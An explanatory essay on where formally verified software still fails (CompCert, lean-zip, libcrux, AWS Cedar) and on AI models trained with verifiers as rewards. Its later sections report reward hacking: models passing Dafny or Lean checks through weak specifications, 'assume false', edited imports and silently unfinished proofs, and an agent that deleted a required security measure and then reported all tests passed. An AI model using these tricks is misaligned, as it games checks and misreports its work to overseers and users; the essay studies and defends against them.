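*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the programs' outputs, so any disagreement revealed a bug in at least one compiler. Over three years they reported hundreds of bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM.

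In the verified compiler CompCert, they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code. All six were in the unverified front end, which prepares C code for the verified stages. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors compiled this function incorrectly:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer, either 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than both, the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, evidently because it compared the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.

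Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. To reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The number's 16-bit field can't hold values below −32,768, but the formal model had no such limit. CompCert's developers had relied on the assembler, which runs next, to catch such numbers, and it did.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs in its verified optimization stages. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages. They did find bugs in CompCert's front end, and CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover the integer conversions that had caused some of them.

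According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), CompCert's theorem applies only if compilation succeeds and the program has no undefined behavior. A compiler crash therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, and Csmith found some crashes too. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer recalls that after the team added the `long long` integer types, Csmith exposed "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in which the compiler stopped with an internal error.

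CompCert's users still have to trust several unproved parts. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists, among others:

- Coq's logic, Coq's translation of CompCert into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler and runtime
- the formal semantics of C that CompCert's proof uses
- the front end, including its handling of structures (groups of related values) that functions receive or return
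- a late stage that expands some placeholders into actual machine instructions, for example to reserve stack memory or copy data
- the conventions by which CompCert's code and libraries from other compilers call each other

Some users limit this list by restricting the code they write. TELEPERM XS, a control platform for nuclear safety systems, uses CompCert but strictly avoids the language extensions its proof does not cover, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

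### lean-zip after 105 million runs

In April 2026, the blogger behind kirancodes.me had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, the AI-written compression library. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, while other tools checked for illegal memory access. It also wrote 48 files modeled on known attacks against zlib.

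The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but it found two bugs outside it. One was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covers. A ZIP file records how much data it contains, and lean-zip did not check this number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes, since it needs 24 for its own records. It computed this sum in 64 bits, so for *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result wrapped around to 23. The program could then read far more data into the array than the reserved space could hold. Like the midpoint bug in binary search, this was an integer overflow, but it was in software that lean-zip's proofs rely on being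 correct. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time.

The clean result for the verified code is only limited evidence that lean-zip's theorems prevented bugs. Lean, like Java and Python, prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. A search for crashes would also usually miss a bug that made the decompressor return the wrong data.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen's libcrux has produced a public argument about what counts as a bug in verified code. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) objected that Cryspen advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance", although the firm had just reported security bugs in Cryspen's libraries. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified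 code, and four are in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan gave Cryspen's account a week after the first post:

| | Kobeissi and Symbolic Software | Bhargavan, for Cryspen |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in unverified code | Nine | Normal for such projects; names two |
| Bugs in verified code | Four | None found as of February 12, 2026 |
| Automatic proof checks | The build skips the proofs of some modules by default | Every change must pass verification again |
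| Documentation | Lists modules as fully verified although the build skips their proofs | States for each library what is proved, and is being made more precise |

Some of the nine bugs in unverified code were serious. A byte-order bug caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging app. Another bug was an integer overflow in hpke-rs. Each message encrypted under the same key needs a different number, which hpke-rs derived from a 32-bit counter. In release builds, the counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the numbers repeated. With some encryption methods, this repetition lets an attacker forge messages.

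Of the four errors in specifications and proofs, the easiest to check is in ML-KEM's decompression, which turns a *d*-bit number *y* back into a number of ordinary size. The standard defines the result as 3,329 · *y* / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so a program first adds half the divisor, which is 2ᵈ⁻¹:

⌊(3,329 · *y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* points out that the F* specification always adds 1,664. This is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and somebody apparently copied it. For *d* = 4 and *y* = 1, the exact quotient is about 208.06, and the two formulas give:

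- Standard: (3,329 + 8) / 16 = 208.6, which rounds down to 208
- Specification: (3,329 + 1,664) / 16 = 312.1, which rounds down to 312

The Rust code that Cryspen shipped uses the correct formula and returns 208, but the specification was wrong and gave 312. The build had skipped the proof that should have connected them. A complete check would have exposed the error, because the proof would have failed on the mismatch.

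Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the formulas disagree on every input for all five values of *d* that ML-KEM uses. They disagree on every input when *d* is 1, 4, 5 or 10. For *d* = 11, the wrong constant is too large by 640, which is less than the divisor of 2,048, so the results differ for 640 of the 2,048 inputs and agree for the rest, including 0.

A second error is in the specification of ML-KEM encryption, which adds two polynomials in different representations, like adding a length in feet to one in meters. The shipped code converts the first polynomial before adding. A third is a lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, all fit in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied it from the lemma for 1-bit numbers. The build skipped the relevant proofs for both of these errors. The fourth is the error in the ML-DSA proofs that made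 some of their axioms false. F* accepts axioms without proof, so even a full check might not have caught it.

Symbolic Software does not report a wrong result from the shipped code for any of these four errors. Bhargavan's statement that nobody had found a bug in verified code therefore still holds if a bug means that a proved program misbehaves. But users who read "verified" in Cryspen's documentation would have assumed that F* had checked the proofs. Symbolic Software says the documentation described at least one module as fully verified when the file's header and the build settings indicated otherwise. Bhargavan's statement that every change must pass verification again may also be true in a narrow sense, since F* reports success for a module when it is set to accept that module's proofs without checking them.

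Bhargavan also describes bugs in HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines generated from verified F* code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the project twice found bugs in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code for processors that the project did not test on. Bhargavan gives no total, but most of the bugs he mentions were in just over 1% of the code.

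Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen sells high-assurance software and related services, and Symbolic Software sells security services, which it advertises at the end of its post on the verified code. They also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them. In its security notice, reproduced in the GitHub Advisory Database (2026), Cryspen credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems it fixed. Readers can check the arithmetic for the rounding constant without relying on either company's account.

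Kobeissi also compared libcrux with a verified cryptographic library from AWS. Both had the same types of failure, but the projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

### Testing a program against its formal model

One can test whether a program differs from its formal model by running it and comparing its behavior with the behavior the model specifies.

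Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK that tests what verified code relies on, rather than the code itself. One part runs the system while repeating and reordering packets, interrupting disk writes and producing fake operating system errors. Another runs the verifier on programs it should reject. A third randomly disables pieces of the implementation. If the damaged program still passes verification, the specification may lack a requirement, as IronFleet's specification did.

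PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the assertion that was always true, and a bug that made Dafny report success after a user had interrupted it. Fonseca and colleagues designed PK after finding these bugs, so this rate does not predict what share of unknown bugs PK would catch in another system.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS tests Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application, against a formal model. The team wrote a simple version of Cedar's main components in about 1,700 lines of Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. Customers use a version with about 15,700 lines of Rust, which nobody has proved correct. Every day, software generates millions of random rules and requests, gives them to both versions and compares the answers.

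The team found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 through random testing. Ten of the 21 came from comparing the Lean and Rust versions, and the other 11 came from testing properties of the Rust code directly, for example that printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule. One disagreement between the versions came from an error in the Lean version, which rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured string length in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users.

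Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three appeared only on inputs that the generator was very unlikely to produce, and the other six were in areas that the tests did not cover, such as malformed rules. One of the first three made the program that checks rules for errors run forever, and the team found it while trying to prove that the Lean version always finishes.

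Random testing depends heavily on the quality of its inputs. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions in the generated rules were simply "true" or "false", which tests almost nothing. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

AWS took a different approach when it replaced the Java engine that decided whether to allow requests to its own services, a billion of them per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how the team wrote a specification of the old engine's behavior in Dafny, proved a fast implementation correct against it, and compiled the implementation to Java. Because the new engine had to make the same decisions as the old one, the team could test the specification against the old engine.

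Random tests found 13 differences between an early version of the specification and the old engine. The team then ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, without using its decisions, and found seven more. All seven came from the specification, and none from the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had left out milliseconds to simplify the proofs, assuming nobody would need them, but the milliseconds sometimes changed the decision. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ real requests. Random testing had also found several bugs in the team's Dafny-to-Java compiler.

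A comparison misses any error that both versions share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, but they would not have noticed a mistake that every compiler made. Shared errors are more likely when one team writes both the formal model and the program, as Cedar's team did.

### How much a clean test run shows

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of all inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently at random. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This equals 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. So if *n* random runs produce no failure, one can say with 95% confidence that

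*p* ≤ 3/*n*

A million clean runs therefore put an upper limit of about three in a million on the failure rate. For the 10¹⁵ requests at AWS, the limit is 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At a billion requests per second, a failure rate at that limit would mean about one wrong decision every four days. The true limit is higher than the formula gives, because real requests often repeat the same rules and so are not independent.

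The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. In the overflow in Lean's runtime, for example, the faulty sum wraps around only if the 64-bit size is one of the 24 largest possible values. A tester who chose sizes uniformly at random would hit one of them with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ per attempt, so even a billion runs would almost certainly miss the bug. An attacker can trigger it by writing the largest value into the file. Fuzzers deliberately try extreme values to find such bugs, but the formula does not apply to their runs because they do not draw inputs independently from a fixed distribution.

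### How far the pattern can be trusted

Classified by the link that failed, the bugs look like this. The CompCert column includes only the six front-end bugs and the two from the processor model:

| Link that failed | Distributed systems | CompCert | lean-zip | libcrux and hpke-rs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal statement (specification, lemma, axiom or processor model) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
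| Library or runtime underneath | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unverified code around the verified part | 9 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Verified code that breaks a proved property | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are partly due to how the rows are defined. If a program breaks a proved property, then the formal model, the checker or something the program relies on must be wrong, and the bug belongs in another row. For example, the stack overflow in Verdi happened inside a function generated from verified code, but it counts as a problem with the runtime. The more informative result is that people searched hard for wrong behavior from any cause in the verified protocols and optimizations, and found little.

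Unverified distributed systems do have protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 in a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals, because those systems have far more features and users than the verified prototypes. They attribute the difference between verified and unverified code to redundancy. A bug survives in verified code only if the programmer makes a mistake and a flaw in the specification or verifier hides exactly that mistake, while in the unverified shim the programmer's mistake is enough.

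Researchers have proved that Raft, the protocol Verdi implements, is correct, but most programmers write their own implementation from the published description. Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, report bugs in every such implementation they tested. In one from HashiCorp, a server handles certain routine messages on a separate thread to save time, while in the proved protocol a server finishes one message before it starts the next. As a result, a server could change its record of which server was in charge halfway through another operation, and the servers ended up with different data. Verdi's developers generated their Raft code from the verified version, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bug in it, though they used different tools and tested it almost a decade earlier.

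The searches also favored some kinds of bug over others. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' source code and specifications and excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. The lean-zip experiment looked mainly for crashes and memory errors. Both searches were more likely to find careless code at the edges of a system than a specification that omits something important. Most of this work also predates the AI models that found so many kernel bugs in the summer of 2026, so a new search of the same systems might find a different mix of bugs.

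The sample is also small, since Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of bugs in a formally verified implementation, the one on CompCert. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) survey more than 30 verified systems in use, from railway controls to air traffic software, and avoid calling any of them "bug-free". Outsiders have probably examined few of these systems as thoroughly as CompCert.

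## What AI models do when trained against a verifier

The developers of CompCert and IronFleet were trying to write correct programs, so any bug that got past the proof did so by accident. Training an AI model against a verifier is riskier because it reinforces any output the verifier accepts, including outputs that exploit a mistake in the specification or the checker.

### How a verifier becomes a reward

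In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training adjusts the network so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For verified programming, the AI model submits a program and a proof, and a verifier such as Dafny scores them, so nobody has to grade the attempts by hand.

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. Attempt *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, gets the advantage

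*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose Dafny accepts one of eight attempts. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4.

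If Dafny accepts all eight attempts or none, the rewards are equal and the AI model learns nothing from the task. As Tan (2026) notes in the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a group of *K* attempts that each succeed with probability *p* has mixed results with probability

1 − *pᴷ* − (1 − *p*)*ᴷ*

If an AI model makes eight attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8%. The model therefore learns very little from hard tasks at first.

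The advantage does not depend on why the verifier accepted an attempt. If an AI model finds an honest proof in 1% of its attempts and a trick in 5%, most of what training reinforces is the trick. There are three ways to get a program accepted without doing the task:

- Change the specification, for example by deleting a postcondition or adding a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs.
- Assume what should be proved, for example with Dafny's statement `assume false`.
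- Meet a specification that was too weak from the start.

Software can catch many changed specifications and added assumptions by comparing the submission with the original task. But this comparison misses the purest form of specification gaming, in which a program meets a weak formal specification but not the intent behind it, because such a program contains nothing forbidden.

### Weak specifications in a Dafny training run

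Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open AI model, on 618 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark and measured its progress on 265 others. The reward was 1 for a program that verified, 0.1 for one that compiled but did not verify, and 0 for anything else. Before giving a reward, software compared the program's preconditions and postconditions with the originals. It also rejected programs that contained `assume false` or the instruction that turns verification off.

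The average reward on the 265 tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 and ended at 0.539. Because the reward includes partial credit, the peak means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.

Tan then examined the outputs that the training software had logged throughout the run for five tasks. The accepted programs were often very short, and the AI model soon settled on nearly the same answer to each task. For example, the only postcondition for a task called Cowbell Packing was that the result be at least 0, so the AI model could pass with a program that consisted only of `result := 0`.

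Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a function that computed *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1 and required the result to equal that function's value, so the AI model called the function. Unlike the Cowbell program, this one returns the right answer, and a user might be happy with it. But it harms training, because calling a ready-made function does not teach an AI model to work out an algorithm. Dafny lets programmers mark a function as usable only in specifications, which would have blocked the call, although the AI model could still have copied the formula.

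Tan also saw the AI model drift toward standard templates that compiled but did not verify. The model was exploiting a fault in the reward, the 0.1 of partial credit, rather than a fault in any specification.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from gaming. But weak specifications are easier to meet, so they should be more common among the successes than among all the tasks. Bursuc and colleagues found faulty specifications behind about a quarter of the successful vericoding solutions they read, and the AI models that wrote those solutions had not been trained on the benchmark's rewards.

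To clean the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for difficulty, how well the specification matched the English description, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. After the cleaning, 1,149 tasks remained, including 196 of the 677 from the collection used in the first run.

On the filtered tasks, the average reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The difference from the first run suggests that the first run had made the AI model look much better at verified programming than it was. The difference does not measure how much gaming occurred, because the new tasks were also harder, came from more sources and required a different answer format.

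Tan next trained a larger AI model, Qwen3-30B, which could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times. The share of filtered tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. But it rarely used the error messages to repair a proof. Of 90 successes in the validation logs, 87 came on the first attempt. In the training logs, the model went on to submit empty or nearly empty edits in more than half of the runs that began with a failure.

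### A reward with an audit

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that gives more partial credit and is harder to cheat. The paper uses two kinds of task. In code generation, the AI model receives a specification and writes the program and the proof. In annotation repair, it receives a correct program and writes only the loop invariants and other hints that the verifier needs.

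Dafny breaks each verification problem into proof obligations, such as showing that a postcondition holds or that an array index stays in range, and reports which ones it could not prove. Before an attempt begins, software counts the obligations *N* in each category of the task. If *e* of them fail in the submitted program, the share proved is

*r* = max(0, *N* − *e*) / *N*

The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that occur in the task. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety conditions have 0.5, and invariants and termination have 0.25. For a task with three postconditions and two safety conditions, a program that fails one postcondition gets

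Ω = (1 · 2/3 + 0.5 · 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.78

The obligation counts are fixed in advance because an AI model could otherwise raise the share proved by adding easy obligations. Suppose the verifier proves one of a program's two real obligations, or 50%. If the program's own invariants also counted, adding eight that are just "true" would raise the share to 90%.

For annotation repair, the software also inserts facts from a known proof into the submitted program and checks whether the AI model's invariants are strong enough to establish them. Adding each fact as another loop invariant weakens this check, because a verifier may assume all of a loop's invariants while checking that the loop preserves them, so the added fact can help prove itself. When Ma and colleagues added facts this way to programs with deliberately empty invariants, most of the facts passed. Inserting each fact as a separate assertion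 cut that rate to roughly a third.

The full score is

*s* = Ω − 1 · [specification changed] − 3 · [proof assumed] + 2 · [verified and audit passed]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. This ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, nothing changed or assumed | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
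| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumed what should be proved | −2 or less |

An audit decides whether the penalties apply, and it overrides the verifier. One part of the audit extracts the specification from the submission and compares it with the original clause by clause, ignoring formatting. The other part looks for constructs that make the verifier skip a proof, such as unchecked assumptions. It uses a list for each language, so it would miss any construct not on the list.

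Two logged episodes show why the audit is needed. In one, the AI model had to supply invariants for a method that removes odd numbers from an array. On its third attempt, it submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove, but the audit detected the missing specification and the submission scored −0.6. The AI model then restored the original text, added the necessary invariant and verified the program properly.

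The other task came from a textbook exercise with an impossible specification. It required a whole number *z* with *x* < *z*² < *y* whenever *y* − *x* is more than 2, but no such number exists for *x* = 4 and *y* = 8. The AI model worked this out and wrote `assume false`, with a comment that the method could not be implemented for all inputs. Dafny accepted the program, and the audit scored it −3. In its next turn, the AI model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. However, it had not hidden the first one, and the reward gave no credit for reporting that a task was impossible.

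Training raised a 35-billion-parameter AI model's success rate on 124 DafnyBench code-generation tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. The tasks were kept out of training, and a solution counted only if it passed both Dafny and the audit. An otherwise identical run with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure reached 71.0%, so most of the gain depended on partial credit. A second AI model, trained to repair annotations and then frozen, also helped by finishing proofs. Without it, the success rate was 88.7%.

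The 93.5% is probably a little high, because Ma and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one that scored best on these same 124 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6% on them without this training.

Before training, between 10% and 45% of DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on the AI model's size. Many of the failures were probably clumsy rewrites, not attempts to cheat. For example, the first submission in the episode about odd numbers failed because it replaced a `for` loop with a `while` loop. The largest model's failure rate later fell to nearly zero.

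The audit protects whatever specification it is given, even a bad one. The one-line Cowbell program doesn't change the specification or add any assumptions, so it would get the full bonus.

### Verified formal models and patches that fail

Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment with a second kind of check. They used SWE-Proof, a benchmark that pairs reported issues in widely used Python projects with specifications of the behavior a fix requires. For each issue, the AI model had to write a patch for the project and a small separate program that formally models the fix, with a proof checked by the Python verifier Nagini. The patch was graded on the project's own tests, which the AI model never saw.

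Before this training, the formal model verified for 76.1% of the 109 issues outside the training set, and the patch passed for 59.6%. Even if every passing patch came with a verified formal model, at least 16.5% of the issues had a verified formal model and a failing patch. That share could be as high as 40.4%, the share of patches that failed.

After training, the best figures were 88.1% for verification and 72.5% for patches. They come from different checkpoints (saved versions of the AI model), so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. The results at each of those checkpoints are:

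| Checkpoint | Formal model verified | Patch passed | Verified with a failing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 76.1% | 59.6% | at least 16.5% |
| Step 20 | 88.1% | 67.9% | at least 20.2% |
| Step 35 | 87.2% | 72.5% | at least 14.7% |

With 109 issues, each patch rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the changes in the last column could easily be noise. The gap between the verification rate and the patch rate is too large to be noise. In a parallel run without the helper that finishes proofs, the verification rate rose from 84.4% to 89.9% by the last checkpoint, while the patch rate rose only from 62.4% to 63.3%.

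In this experiment, at least one in seven attempts had a valid proof and a patch that failed its tests. This can happen when a program is translated into a formal model, because no theorem connects the patch to that model. An AI model can describe the right behavior in Nagini, prove it, and then make a mistake in the real code. The specification may also leave out something that the tests check. The published rates do not separate these causes, and they are not evidence of gaming, because the reward also included the test results.

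Tests can be wrong too. SWE-Proof takes its issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites Rajan's finding that the tests for 28.5% of that benchmark's tasks accept at least one incorrect patch. Such tests make the gap look smaller than it is.

Other tests contradict the issue description and so reject correct patches, which makes the gap look larger. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, collected 22 such conflicts from recent GitHub projects. They also created conflicts by altering SWE-bench tests, and report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of the altered tasks. In one case, an agent deleted a security measure it had been explicitly told to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

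Their tool looks for these conflicts before any agent starts work. One AI agent translates the task description into Lean without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and Lean's kernel checks a proof that the two are incompatible. The tool proved a conflict for 51.1% of the altered tasks and for eight of the 22 natural ones. Biyani and Dvijotham reviewed 60 of the proofs by hand and judged the translations faithful to the original task in 52.

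### False proofs from Lean provers

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest record of gaming during training. It describes a 560-billion-parameter AI model for Lean whose share of accepted proofs on the training tasks rose sharply around step 80. The verifier checked that each file compiled and that the theorem's statement was unchanged. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, including imports and supporting definitions, and so change what the statement meant.

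The team wrote a stricter check that parses each file and looks for these tricks, then restarted training from step 80. To compare the two versions, they had each write proofs for 1,024 training tasks:

| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and unchanged statement | 999 | 702 |
| Both, and the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

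The repaired version has 74% more valid proofs under the stricter check, although it looks much worse under the old checks. Still, 203 of the 702 proofs that passed the old checks failed the stricter one, so 16 steps of training with the repaired reward had not eliminated the problem. The stricter check may also have gaps, because a separate parser might misread notation that a file defines for itself. Comparator avoids this problem.

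Another AI model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, used a flaw in Lean itself. The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for a theorem that might help. If the tactic does not complete the proof, it leaves a placeholder, and Lean should warn that the proof is unfinished. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that in versions before 4.20.0, a certain kind of type mismatch suppressed the warning. A file with an unfinished proof could then compile without a warning and without containing the word `sorry`.

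DeepSeek's developers reported that their AI model did this. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) later measured how often it happened on 659 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. Vamshi and Yang used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that compiled, and identified false proofs by checking for `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for a missing proof.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved according to the compiler | Solved after the audit |
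|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Tree search here means that the AI model breaks a problem into steps and spends more attempts on the steps that have scored well. Raising the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 produced five more accepted solutions, but only one was real. The AI model did not change between these runs. A flaw in a checker therefore matters even without further training, because a longer search also has more chances to hit it.

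DeepSeek trained this AI model with Lean's verdicts as the reward, so training probably reinforced the trick. These counts were taken after training, so they can't show when the model started using it. They do show that the software that decided what counted as solved accepted the false proofs, while Lean's record of axioms remained accurate.

### Testing a reward before training

Developers can look for such flaws before any AI model trains on them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) did this by fuzzing, which here means generating many answers known to be wrong and seeing which ones a checker accepts. Ray wrote faulty and strict versions of three simple checkers, for mathematical answers, commands that an AI agent sends to other software, and short programs. One faulty version accepted any answer whose first number was right.

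The faulty checkers accepted between 56% and 87% of the wrong answers, and the strict ones accepted none. Ray then ran a simple search that kept and varied whatever scored well. With the faulty mathematics checker, the average reward reached 0.967 while only 15% of the answers were correct. With the strict checker, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of the answers were correct. When Ray drew answers from a fixed collection and submitted them to the faulty mathematics checker, two queries were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials, and four were enough in all 100.

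Because Ray planted these faults, the figures show how quickly a search finds an existing fault, not how common such faults are in practice. In a test of existing software, the library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, but all 10 contained the right value and only failed to mark it as the final answer.

A low error rate can also be misleading. Another existing tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but it had failed to parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many inputs a checker could parse.

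Arunkumar and colleagues studied training with an imperfect checker in a setting where the correct score can be computed exactly. An access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten facts about it, such as the user's role. The AI model explains a decision by naming the facts it depended on. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, software can work out which facts mattered. The team trained small AI models with several flawed checkers and also recorded the correct score.

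One flawed checker tested only whether the named facts were enough to determine the decision. Naming all ten facts always passes this test, and the AI model moved toward doing so during training. In one explanation it named eight facts when three were enough. On requests it had not trained on, the flawed checker's score reached 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact checker instead raised the exact score to 0.871.

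When the checker looked only at whether the AI model had named the right decision, the model nearly always passed, so in 137 of 150 training steps all rewards were equal and the model learned nothing. Random errors in the checker weakened the training signal but did not teach the model a particular way to fool the checker.

Before training, the team gave each checker pairs of explanations, counted how often it preferred the worse one, and measured whether its scores were too high or too low on average. These measurements, along with a short trial run to see how often the rewards were all equal, predicted which kind of failure would follow. Among checkers with the same rate of wrong preferences, those that scored too generously did more harm. The harm varied a lot between setups, and the team could not explain why.

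A weak specification lets a verifier accept incorrect outputs, while a solver that fails to finish checking correct proofs makes it reject correct ones. If the result carries over to formal verification, weak specifications are the more serious problem for training. Nobody has tested that directly, and the experiments used AI models with only about four billion parameters.

### Searches that found no gaming

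Vamshi and Yang ran the same axiom check on two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover, across four benchmarks. None of these provers' accepted proofs depended on a missing proof, although the version of Lean used for the tests still had the flaw. None of DeepSeek's accepted proofs outside the Putnam problems did either. DeepSeek's prover tried the trick on one of a set of 200 physics problems, but the attempt did not compile.

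This is evidence against the claim in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Both of the other provers had trained on Lean's verdicts. They may never have come across this loophole, or it may not have raised their reward in their training setups. The check finds proofs that depend on a missing proof, but it could miss a proof that exploits a bug in the kernel, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did.

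In the experiment with patches, no submission contained a forbidden assumption. The audit found altered specifications in a median of 0.8% of training submissions with the helper and 0.4% without it. Ma and colleagues had also blocked the usual ways to cheat on tests. The AI model had no network access and could not see the correct solution, the software discarded any edits to test files, and grading took place on a fresh copy of the project.

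They also checked whether the AI model had come to rely on the helper that finishes proofs. Apparently it had not, since it wrote an average of 7.00 lines of proof per DafnyBench program with the helper and 7.11 without it.

Performance on unfamiliar tasks is more indirect evidence. After the largest AI model was trained on Dafny, its success rate on code-generation tasks in Verus, which it had not trained on, rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. The improvement could not have come from a trick that works only in Dafny, but it could have come from a habit of looking for weak specifications, which neither the audit nor the success rate would reveal.

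## How far a model could exploit the remaining errors

Some AI provers learned to get false proofs accepted during training, while others with the same opportunity apparently did not. Whether a more capable AI model could exploit the remaining errors on a large scale depends on five premises:

1. The checker accepts some wrong artifacts.
2. The AI model can produce such artifacts.
3. Producing them is sometimes easier than doing the task.
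4. Training or search finds them.
5. Later review misses them.

An exploit reaches users only if all five hold, so a defense that breaks one of them is enough.

### Errors within an AI model's reach

Few people dispute the first premise. Kernels have had soundness bugs, and wrong formal statements are more common. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses a collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

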